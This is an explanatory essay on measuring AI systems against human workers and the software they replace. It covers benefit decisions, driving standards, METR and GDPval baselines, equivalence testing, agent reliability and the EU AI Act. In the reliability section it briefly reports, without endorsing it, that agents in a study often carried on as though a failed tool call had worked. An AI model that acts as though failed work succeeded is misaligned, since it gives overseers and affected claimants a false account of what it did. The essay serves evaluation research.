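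Galetta (2023) argues that the basic legal requirements for public decisions stay the same whatever technology an authority uses. But according to Conticelli (2026), people affected by automated decisions can in practice have weaker safeguards than if an official had handled the whole case. Three of an official's duties are especially hard to check from results.

Some official decisions require discretion. Brennan and colleagues compare two imaginary benefits. The first goes to everyone listed as a citizen in a database, which a computer can check as well as a person can. The second goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, which somebody has to judge. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel also treats deciding whether a person made "reasonable efforts" as a matter of discretion.

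Suppose two councils each suspend the same 40 claims. In one, an officer considered whether each claimant would face hardship. In the other, a program suspended every claim with a mismatched wage record, and by luck none of the 40 claimants faced hardship. The second council applied a blanket policy, contrary to the government's guidance. The New South Wales Ombudsman, quoted by Brennan and colleagues, regards a system's outputs as unlawful if the system stops officials from exercising their statutory discretion.

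A tester could expose the difference by adding a letter about hardship to one file and rerunning it. The program would still suspend the claim, while an AI agent might well respond to the letter. Brennan and colleagues doubt that AI, however sophisticated, can assess individual circumstances in a nuanced way. This now looks too sweeping for a system that can read the letter and work out why it matters. McCann (2023) argues in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that an algorithm, however capable, isn't itself a place where discretion is exercised. The danger, in McCann's view, is that it changes the relationships between the people involved in ways that reduce their discretion and commitment. An officer who has to explain every departure from the system's recommendation will probably depart from it less often.

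Officials hear claimants partly to get the right result, because a claimant may know something that isn't in the file. English law recognises this to some extent. Since 2015, a court reviewing an official's decision must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the mistake. This is a kind of equivalence test for outcomes, and a council could use it to defend an agent that refused a hopeless claim without hearing the claimant. The defence is weaker if her explanation might have mattered, since nobody knows what she would have said.

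A hearing also needs a listener who can act on what the claimant says. Under the NDIS bill as introduced, only the head of the agency, not the staff who spoke to disabled people, could use the new power to replace a computer's wrong decision. The bill did not require the head to consider a request to do so.

The duty to give reasons is harder to automate than it looks. A language model can write a clearer refusal letter than most officials, but it could write an equally clear letter for the opposite result. The reasons are useful to a claimant or a tribunal only if they are the ones that led to the refusal, which is why the words "actually applied" in the 2025 ruling matter. A council can test a simple system's reasons by rerunning it with one fact changed, as a lender can with a credit model. This is much harder with an agent that spent a week emailing the claimant and her employer, because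 their replies might differ the second time. The council would need to record what the agent read, what questions it sent and when it reached the decision to refuse.

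## Which human is the yardstick: driving standards and AI evaluations

An AI agent that decides claims as well as an officer who approves them in under a minute would be much worse than an officer who reads every letter. Both officers do the same job, so anyone who says the agent has reached "human level" has to specify which human they are comparing it with.

There are at least six candidates for the yardstick. Suppose the council's agent gets 40 claims wrong in every 1,000. The comparison figures below are invented, but a real council could easily find differences this large.

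| Comparator | In the benefits office | Wrong per 1,000 | Does the agent match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average worker | All benefits staff in the country | 50 | Yes |
| The competent worker | A trained clerk who reads the whole file | 30 | No |
| The best worker | The most accurate clerk in the best office | 10 | No |
| The worker actually replaced | A temp covering an unfilled post | 70 | Yes |
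| A worker using AI | A trained clerk who checks the agent's drafts | 20 | No |
| No service | Claims wait for months with nobody to decide them | No decisions | Yes |

For a council choosing what to do next month, the sensible comparison is between the agent and whatever the council would do otherwise. That might be hiring the temp, but if the council can afford a trained clerk who uses the agent, the agent alone is the worse option. Comparing the agent only with the temp also makes the worst-run offices the easiest to automate, because they have set the lowest standard. "No service" is a fair comparison where nobody is available to do the work, as in clinics without an eye doctor, but much less fair if the council left the post empty to save money.

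### The careful and competent driver

Driving law specifies its human yardstick most explicitly. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging this. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Motoring law already used a similar phrase to define careless driving, which a person commits by driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

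That driver is safer than the average one, because crash statistics include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have 1 crash per million miles, while the others have 6, making the average 1.5. A self-driving car with 1.2 crashes per million miles would beat the average but fail the Act's standard, even though replacing a typical mix of drivers with it would make the roads safer.

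Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) sets out the principles' second aim, which is that road safety in Great Britain must be better with the authorised vehicles than it would be without them. A car can pass the first test and still fail this one. For example, self-driving cars with 0.9 crashes per million miles would be safer than a careful driver, and would have about 90 crashes over 100 million miles. But if 70 million of those miles replaced train journeys, ordinary drivers would have driven only the other 30 million and had about 45 crashes. The country would end up with about 45 more crashes.

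The Act does not quantify either aim. In the summer of 2025 the government asked for evidence on how to describe the standard and measure performance against it, according to its consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*. In June 2026 the government was consulting on draft principles.

### One cut-in, step by step

UN Regulation 157 governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake a car within its lane on a motorway. Its numerical limits include a minimum distance from the car in front, normally 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, according to the text on Lexploria. The regulation also has specific requirements for stationary obstacles, braking cars and cars that cut in. In other situations, the system must reduce the risk at least as far as "a competent and careful human driver" could, according to the text in *Annex B revised monitoring and control tests*, a British government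 assessment.

Annex 3 of the regulation describes two mathematical models of that driver. In the simpler one, the driver starts to react when a car in the next lane drifts more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane and the two cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, which slows the car by about 27 km/h every second.

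If this driver is doing 60 km/h and a car doing 30 km/h starts to drift into the driver's path 15 metres ahead, the gap closes at 8.33 metres a second. At that rate the cars would collide in 1.8 seconds, so the driver reacts.

| Stage | Time | Gap closed | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the drift | 0.4 s | 3.3 m | 11.7 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 6.3 m | 5.4 m |
| Building up to full braking | 0.6 s | 4.5 m | 0.9 m |
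| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.8 s | 2.4 m | None |

The driver needs about 16.5 metres but has only 15, so the cars collide with a speed difference of about 17 km/h. By this yardstick, a system that crashed at 15 metres would have done no worse than a competent and careful human, but one that crashed at 20 metres would have done worse. Software that started braking 0.2 seconds after the drift began would need less than 9 metres, so it would avoid a crash at either distance.

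The regulation's specific rule for cut-ins is slightly tougher than the model driver. It assumes that once a system has detected the car drifting for 0.72 seconds, it needs another 0.35 seconds before it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. In this example, the delay and braking take about 14.7 metres, so a system with 0.72 seconds of warning would have to avoid the collision.

Neither model seems much like a careful driver. When researchers ran both through 38 near-crashes that real drivers had escaped, one braked later than the humans and crashed in some cases. The other braked much earlier than people do. The driver in the example can also only do nothing or brake fully, whereas a defensive driver would probably have eased off the accelerator on seeing a car hover near the line. So the regulation specifies its reference driver precisely, but that driver has not been well tested as a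 model of careful driving.

### Driverless cars against crash records

Crash records cover real drivers, but a raw comparison can be badly misleading. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. These figures make autonomous vehicles look only a little safer, but the incident count includes near-misses and software faults that nobody would report to the police after an ordinary drive. The autonomous rate also divides incidents from several places by the miles driven in California alone.

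Better comparisons exist for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury than in human benchmarks, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

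The researchers adjusted the human benchmark for vehicle type, road type and underreporting. The first two matter because Waymo's cars drive mostly on city streets, while national figures include lorries and long stretches of quiet motorway. The third matters because human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while American rules require companies to report crashes involving their automated cars. If the police hear of only 6 in 10 human crashes, a recorded rate of 3 per million miles means a true rate of 5. Kusano and several co-authors work for Waymo, so outside checks of these adjustments would be valuable.

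Using insurance claims avoids some of the reporting problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The study compared Waymo with the overall driving population and with drivers of the latest cars with modern driver-assistance features.

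| Reduction in claims with Waymo | Against all drivers | Against drivers of the newest cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 92% | 90% |

The second comparator, drivers of the newest cars, is harder to beat. Judging by the figures, these drivers made about 14% fewer property claims and about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, but Waymo's lead over them is nearly as large.

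Neither group is limited to careful and competent drivers, so the study doesn't fully answer the British question. It nearly does, though, because to match Waymo, careful drivers would have to make about a tenth as many injury claims as drivers of the newest cars, which seems unlikely. Chen and Shladover compared robotaxi crash rates in San Francisco with those of Uber drivers, who are probably the closest match to the people a robotaxi replaces.

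Deaths are too rare for any of these comparisons. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused less than one death over the 56.7 million miles in the 2025 comparison. A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its rate was below the national one. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles with no driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. It could soon have enough miles, if its software has changed little enough to count them all together.

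### How researchers build a human baseline

Writing software and drafting accounts have no equivalent of the crash records kept for driving. So researchers who want a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the task given to the AI, usually have to recruit people and pay them to take the test.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish as quickly as possible. A review of METR's original paper, emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, says METR paid extra for speed or success, but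 some people gave up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that METR recorded the sessions and let people use the web but not AI assistants, except on one group of research tasks.

Each of these choices changes the result. People who earn a bonus for speed may check their work less. A professional who normally works with an AI assistant will be slower without one. Chance also matters a lot when there are few participants. If three people score 60, 75 and 90 out of 100, their average is 75, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38 to 112, beyond the top of the scale. A model that scores 80 has beaten these three people's average, but the test provides very little evidence about how the model compares with anyone else.

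Researchers often don't report enough about human baselines for readers to judge the comparison with AI. The *HumanVQA* (2026) audit covered 101 reports on benchmarks, mostly tests of how well models understand images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people taking the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks companies for the number of participants, the testing conditions and any important difference between the human test and the AI's. A company without a human baseline has to explain why and justify whatever it used instead.

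The AI's test conditions matter just as much. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles without instructions, and 99.9% with different software connecting it to the test, according to EconoTimes (2026). The second setup let the model keep its earlier reasoning between steps, and with it the model also used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. A person remembers the previous step without any special setup, so the higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with human results.

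Even with a perfectly reported baseline, comparing AI with humans is difficult. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that managing the risks of AI that replaces human activity requires some baseline for comparison, but that this is "difficult to systematize" because AI systems carry out different tasks from humans and perform the same tasks differently. Driving tests can mislead in the same way as medical exams. A reaction-time test suits human drivers, whose weak point is attention, but software can react in a fraction of the time and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry.

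### GDPval and the blind comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to compare AI with experts on ordinary office work. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Graders compare the AI's finished work with the expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. The AI is therefore measured against a very experienced professional, well above the average worker in the table.

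The usual score is the share of comparisons with a human expert that the AI wins or ties. If the AI wins 30 out of 100, ties 20 and loses 50, it scores 50%, which sounds like parity, but by the same measure the expert scores 70%.

In 2025 Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work. Progress since then is harder to follow because, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* does advertise "professional outputs that match industry standards".

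Other researchers now run the test with an AI as the grader. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a Gemini model compares the two pieces of work, with the names hidden and the order balanced. The study gives the AI being tested the full dollar value of every task it wins or ties and nothing for a task it loses. This makes the totals easy to add up, but it treats a slightly clumsy report the same as one that would have ruined the client. The result also depends on the grader noticing errors such as a wrong figure in a neat spreadsheet.

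### Task length as a measure

METR instead uses people to measure how long tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, regardless of how long the model takes.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is:

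chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, which is the more relevant figure for a company that needs fairly reliable work.

In November 2026 METR reported new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had warned in May that its older tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

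Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model's coding results are a poor guide to how well it would do the rest of a research job.

### How much the human times matter

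METR estimates a task's length from the people who finished it, using the geometric mean, which gives very long times less weight than an ordinary average. Say one person takes 2 hours, another takes 8 and a third gives up after 10. METR would use the two successes:

√(2 × 8) = 4 hours

But the third person's attempt shows that the task is harder than that. If we count it as 10 hours, the estimate rises to the cube root of 2 × 8 × 10, or about 5.4 hours. This also lengthens the estimated horizon of a model that can do the task.

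*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take humans. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the estimates as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 4-hour horizon could be under 2 hours or over 9. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of which human they now match.

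The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

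The fixed 50% target may also be unfair to the models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing them with the success rates people actually achieved. If skilled people finish only 40% of the longest tasks, a model that finishes 45% misses METR's target but outperforms the humans. METR has played down its human success rates because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. That is a good reason for caution, and it suggests that better-paid participants would be harder for models to beat.

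Of the comparators in the table, the person using AI changes fastest. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An AI system that performed as well as a professional using last year's assistant might therefore do much worse than the same professional using this year's.

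### The job around the task

METR's tasks are self-contained so that people and models start with the same information. METR compares its human participants to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says that people who already know a project would probably be faster. This is one reason it gives why an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job. It adds that its tasks are mostly technical, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

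Tests on real work suggest that the choice of human comparator matters. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the test. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's claim to match industry standards could still be true, since an employee of one organisation is a different comparator from a professional in general.

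Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on a general index. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible to finish. Still, only a very large error would close the gap.

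METR runs each task six times and checks for cheating. On tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could fix some of the mixed results by rerunning the model, but that wouldn't help with the tasks it always fails. Six runs are also too few to measure the risk of rare disasters. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks.

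Neither GDPval nor METR's tests cover what happens after the work is delivered. One GDPval task is to prepare a profit and loss statement for a music tour. An accountant who did this for a real client would have to answer the tour manager's questions, correct the figures when a late invoice arrived, and perhaps pay for a serious mistake. Researchers could test part of this by sending the late invoice a week after delivery and grading the revised statement too.

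## Replacing ordinary software with AI

When the council in the Housing Benefit example replaces its rule-based program with an AI agent, it can ask for a stricter kind of equivalence than if it were replacing a clerk. A rule-based program is consistent enough to copy exactly, so the council can ask that the agent give the same output as the program for every possible input.

### Why nobody can prove it in general

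No general method can determine whether two given programs are equivalent in this sense. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can determine whether a program will eventually finish or run forever.

No method can determine whether two programs are equivalent for every possible pair. For any program P, someone could write one program that prints "done" immediately and another that runs P, ignores its output, and then prints "done". These two programs are equivalent exactly when P finishes, so a method for checking equivalence would also determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved no method can do for every program.

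Engineers can still prove things about a particular pair of programs. A benefits program always finishes and accepts a limited range of inputs, so in principle the council could test them all. But a form with ten boxes and 1,000 possible entries in each allows 10³⁰ claims, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 30 trillion years.

The alternative is to reason from the code. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, did this when it rewrote the software that checks whether a request may reach a customer's data. According to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, its engineers verified the new code against a written specification as they built it. They still needed tests to find out whether the specification matched what the old system did. Proof is much less suited to the council's agent, because nobody can write a complete specification for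 reading a rambling email.

### Running both systems side by side

Engineers usually run the old and new systems in parallel instead of proving them equivalent. They feed both systems the same inputs, act only on the old system's answers, and record every disagreement. AWS compared its new software with the old on 10¹⁵ samples of real traffic before switching over.

Engineers also compare systems on artificial inputs. AWS wrote a second access-control system, Cedar, in one programming language and modelled it in another, the proof language Lean. According to the Lean project, AWS generates millions of random inputs and checks that the model and the real code produce identical outputs. Careful teams use both random inputs and real traffic, because random inputs reach odd combinations that real customers rarely produce, while real traffic shows how often the systems would disagree in practice.

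A person needs to study the cases where the software and the AI disagree. Say a council runs its existing program and an AI agent on the same 3,000 claims, and they differ on 30. An officer might find that the agent misread a payslip in 14 cases, that the program was wrong in 11 because the claimant had put their wages in the wrong box, and that the regulations allow either answer in the other 5. If the council only counted disagreements, it would mark the agent down for the 11 claims where the agent was right and the program was wrong.

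The officer should also read some of the claims on which the two systems agreed. If both rely on the same wage record and the record is wrong, they will agree on the wrong award, and running them in parallel won't reveal the error.

Parallel running works less well for agents. A program that only calculates an award can run in the background without affecting anybody, but an agent that emails claimants would leave them with confusing messages from two systems. If the council blocks the emails, the agent never gets a reply, and the test covers only its first step.

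In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated customer and a private copy of a business's databases. They then checked the final records for missing, wrong or extra changes, so the agents could reach the right result by different routes. However, a simulated customer is probably more cooperative than a real one.

### What 3,000 clean cases show

If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n test cases is:

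(1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI system agrees with the software it replaces on all n test cases, the 95% upper bound on its disagreement rate is the rate at which the chance of seeing no disagreements would be 5%. For large n, this is about 3/n, so 3,000 cases without a disagreement give an upper bound of about 0.1%. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one disagreement.

A bound of 0.1% sounds low, but for a national agency that handles ten million transactions a year it still permits 10,000 disagreements.

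| Test cases, no disagreements | 95% upper bound | Disagreements it permits in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A single disagreement in 3,000 cases raises the upper bound on the disagreement rate to about 0.16%. If engineers then fix the fault and rerun the same cases, they will get a perfect score, but they need 3,000 new cases to claim 0.1% again because they adjusted the system to pass the old ones.

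The bound holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones. If 2% of the agency's transactions involve self-employed people, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 60 of them. Even if the test finds no errors in those 60, the bound for that group is no tighter than 5%. If the agency left self-employed people out because their files are messy, it has no bound for them, and the new system could get all 200,000 of their transactions wrong. A test that ran in February also can't show how the system will handle the new benefit rates in April.

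### AI that writes the new program

AI can replace old software by writing an ordinary program to take its place. Ladybird, an open-source web browser, needed to move part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, a newer programming language. The developer Andreas Kling translated it with AI coding agents, steering them with hundreds of small prompts and then asking different models to look for mistakes. Kling (2026) reports that this produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks and estimates that the work would have taken multiple months by hand.

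Kling required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and they did on 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript test suite and 12,461 of the project's own. Ladybird (2026) has since made the Rust version the default on all platforms.

If the 65,359 tests passed without a failure were a random sample of web pages, they would put an upper bound of about 1 in 22,000 on the failure rate. But programmers wrote the standard suite to cover unusual cases in the language, so it is probably a harder test than ordinary browsing, and it doesn't support a precise failure rate.

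The AI finished its work before the tests began. Ladybird's users run an ordinary program, so if it handles a page correctly today, it will handle the same page correctly tomorrow. For a job with fixed rules, such as calculating an award, a council would often do better to have AI write or update the program than to have AI calculate each award.

### AI that does the work itself

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent with an ordinary script for downloading patients' scan reports from a laboratory's website, a job a Brazilian breast specialist had been doing by hand. The script followed programmed steps, while the agent used a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, to work out where to click from written instructions. Both systems processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

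| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of 456 | 451 | 440 |
| Reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the website's layout hadn't changed. The researchers traced the script's errors to code that sometimes opened the wrong part of the page, corrected it, and saw no more of them. They left the question of why the agent's results varied to future work.

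The conditions favoured the script because the website's layout never changed. Layout changes tend to break scripts, whereas agents are supposed to adapt to them. A stronger model would probably also have made fewer mistakes, but at a higher price.

### Succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and each run is independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A claimant whose award the agent recalculates every month as their wages change would have about a 57% chance of getting at least one wrong award in eight months.

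In practice, runs aren't independent in this way because some tasks are harder than others. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim.

| Model | Success rate per run | Tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

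Claude Opus 5 succeeded 20 times out of 20 on nearly half the tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have done this on almost none of them, so it is dependable on some tasks and poor or erratic on others.

Claude Opus 5's success rate on single runs is only 9 points higher than Kimi-K3's, but it is much more dependable. It always succeeded on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 17.6% for Kimi-K3. On the remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in about 36% of runs and Kimi-K3 in about half. A council would do much better with Claude Opus 5, because it could leave the agent the kinds of claim that it always gets right and send the others to a clerk. The council would need many test runs to identify those kinds, since the agent can pass several tests on a kind of claim that it gets wrong one time in ten and fail later.

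On average across the models, about 80% of failures happened because the agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. Sometimes it carried on as though the action had worked. A well-written program that can't find a claimant's record stops and reports an error, which is much easier for staff to notice.

Some of the variation between runs arises because a language model picks each word partly at random. Developers can usually turn this randomness off, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did so wherever the model allowed it and still got different results on repeated runs. Computers round off as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. A tiny difference can change one word, and then everything after it. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On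 the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, found that removing the randomness made two smaller models more consistent and a third less consistent.

Small changes in wording can also affect the result. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that timed out, but were sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions. A claimant who writes "I've been let go" might get a different result from one who writes "I lost my job". When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues spelled out what counted as success, the share of tasks that a GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. The council can clarify its own instructions in the same way, but it can't control how claimants word their emails.

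Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Newer models may be more reliable, but a buyer can't assume so from a higher accuracy score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeating the tests and setting minimum acceptable results before the first run, for the same reason that medical researchers set a non-inferiority margin in advance.

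The supplier may also replace the model. A council can usually choose when to upgrade an ordinary program it has installed, but if it rents a language model over the internet, the supplier can retire the version the council tested. The council cannot work out from a description of the new version which awards will change, so it has to run the 3,000 test cases again.

### Which software the law calls AI

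Even if the agent gave exactly the same awards as the program, the law might treat the two differently. The EU's AI Act covers "AI systems" and general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, but not ordinary software. Replacing a program with an AI system that does the same job can therefore bring new legal duties.

The Act defines an AI system partly as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) divides the definition into seven elements. The system must run on a machine, have some autonomy, pursue objectives, infer how to produce outputs, produce them, and be able to influence its surroundings. The remaining element, adapting after release, is optional. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle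 what the definition means.

In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada argues that most elements of the definition exclude very little, since all software runs on a machine and nearly all of it produces something. The inference requirement excludes the most. The Commission excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a spreadsheet or a database filter. It also excludes very simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's. Software that learned from data generally counts as AI.

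The Act would therefore probably cover the council's agent but not its rule-based program. In an EU country, the agent would also be high-risk if it assessed people's eligibility for benefits, so it would have to meet requirements on risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

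Other cases are harder to classify. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI because they draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists encoded. A benefits program that follows fixed steps falls outside the definition, but one that combines hundreds of encoded rules to reach a conclusion might fall within it, even if both made the same awards. Many banks build their credit scorecards with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating a probability. Villalobos-Quesada examines a medical questionnaire that uses the same method and notes that the Commission sets no threshold for when a prediction system is too simple to count as AI.

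The Commission doesn't discuss whether the exclusion covers a program that AI wrote, like Ladybird's. The exclusion is for rules defined "solely by natural persons", and a coding agent isn't a natural person. But it would be odd if a benefits program became an AI system merely because AI had translated it, when its rules still came from the regulations and its output was identical. A court would probably ask whether the finished program infers anything.

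There is good reason to regulate an AI agent more strictly than software that follows fixed rules. Officials can read fixed rules before anyone relies on them, and the same inputs always give the same result. But fixed rules can also do great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, largely for debts calculated by spreading their annual income evenly across the year. A calculation that simple would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, so a government that replaced it with a careful AI agent would take on more duties under the Act.

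### When an update makes a new system

The AI Act also has a test for when a changed AI system counts as a new one. A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone sells it or puts it into use. It needs another assessment after a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026) explains the test in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee or plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

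Schnurr's main example is a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions as well, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether a modification is substantial if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications or lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist, or if the supplier swaps the underlying language model for a newer version that changes the system's accuracy. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

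Whether a swap counts as a planned change depends largely on how broadly the provider, usually the company that developed the system, wrote the original assessment. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice. A provider could state in advance that it will accept a new model only if it passes a specified comparison with the current one, much as the FDA lets makers of medical devices plan their updates. The provider would then have a good case that a swap that passed was a planned change. But if regulators accept vague plans, a provider could use one to cover almost any change.

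Under general EU product rules, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on parts that a modification didn't affect. This saves a lot of work with ordinary software, since a programmer who changes the rent formula can often show that the income formula is unaffected. But replacing an AI agent's language model could change its behaviour on any claim, so it is hard to tell which old test results are still valid.

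The effects can also spread to systems that nobody changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's AI estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to set how readily it raises alarms on the ward. If the supplier recalibrates the first system under an approved plan, the alarms may become less reliable, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

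A buyer can also take on the provider's duties. If the council licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds it into a tool for assessing claims, it changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. Under the Act, the council then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must arrange the conformity assessment itself. It may have had no such duties when it bought its rule-based program from a software company.

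Repeated updates can also cause the kind of drift that chains of predicates allow in medical devices. The council can prevent this by comparing every new version with the old program. Unlike a clerk's skills, the program won't deteriorate from disuse, but someone would have to update it with each year's benefit rates.

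## Equal accuracy per case, different harm across many cases

Comparing each new version of the agent with the old program shows the council how often the agent is wrong, but not how its errors are spread. A thousand clerks who each get 1% of claims wrong make mostly unrelated mistakes. One system with the same error rate can repeat the same mistake many times, often on the same kind of claimant.

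### How far the total can swing

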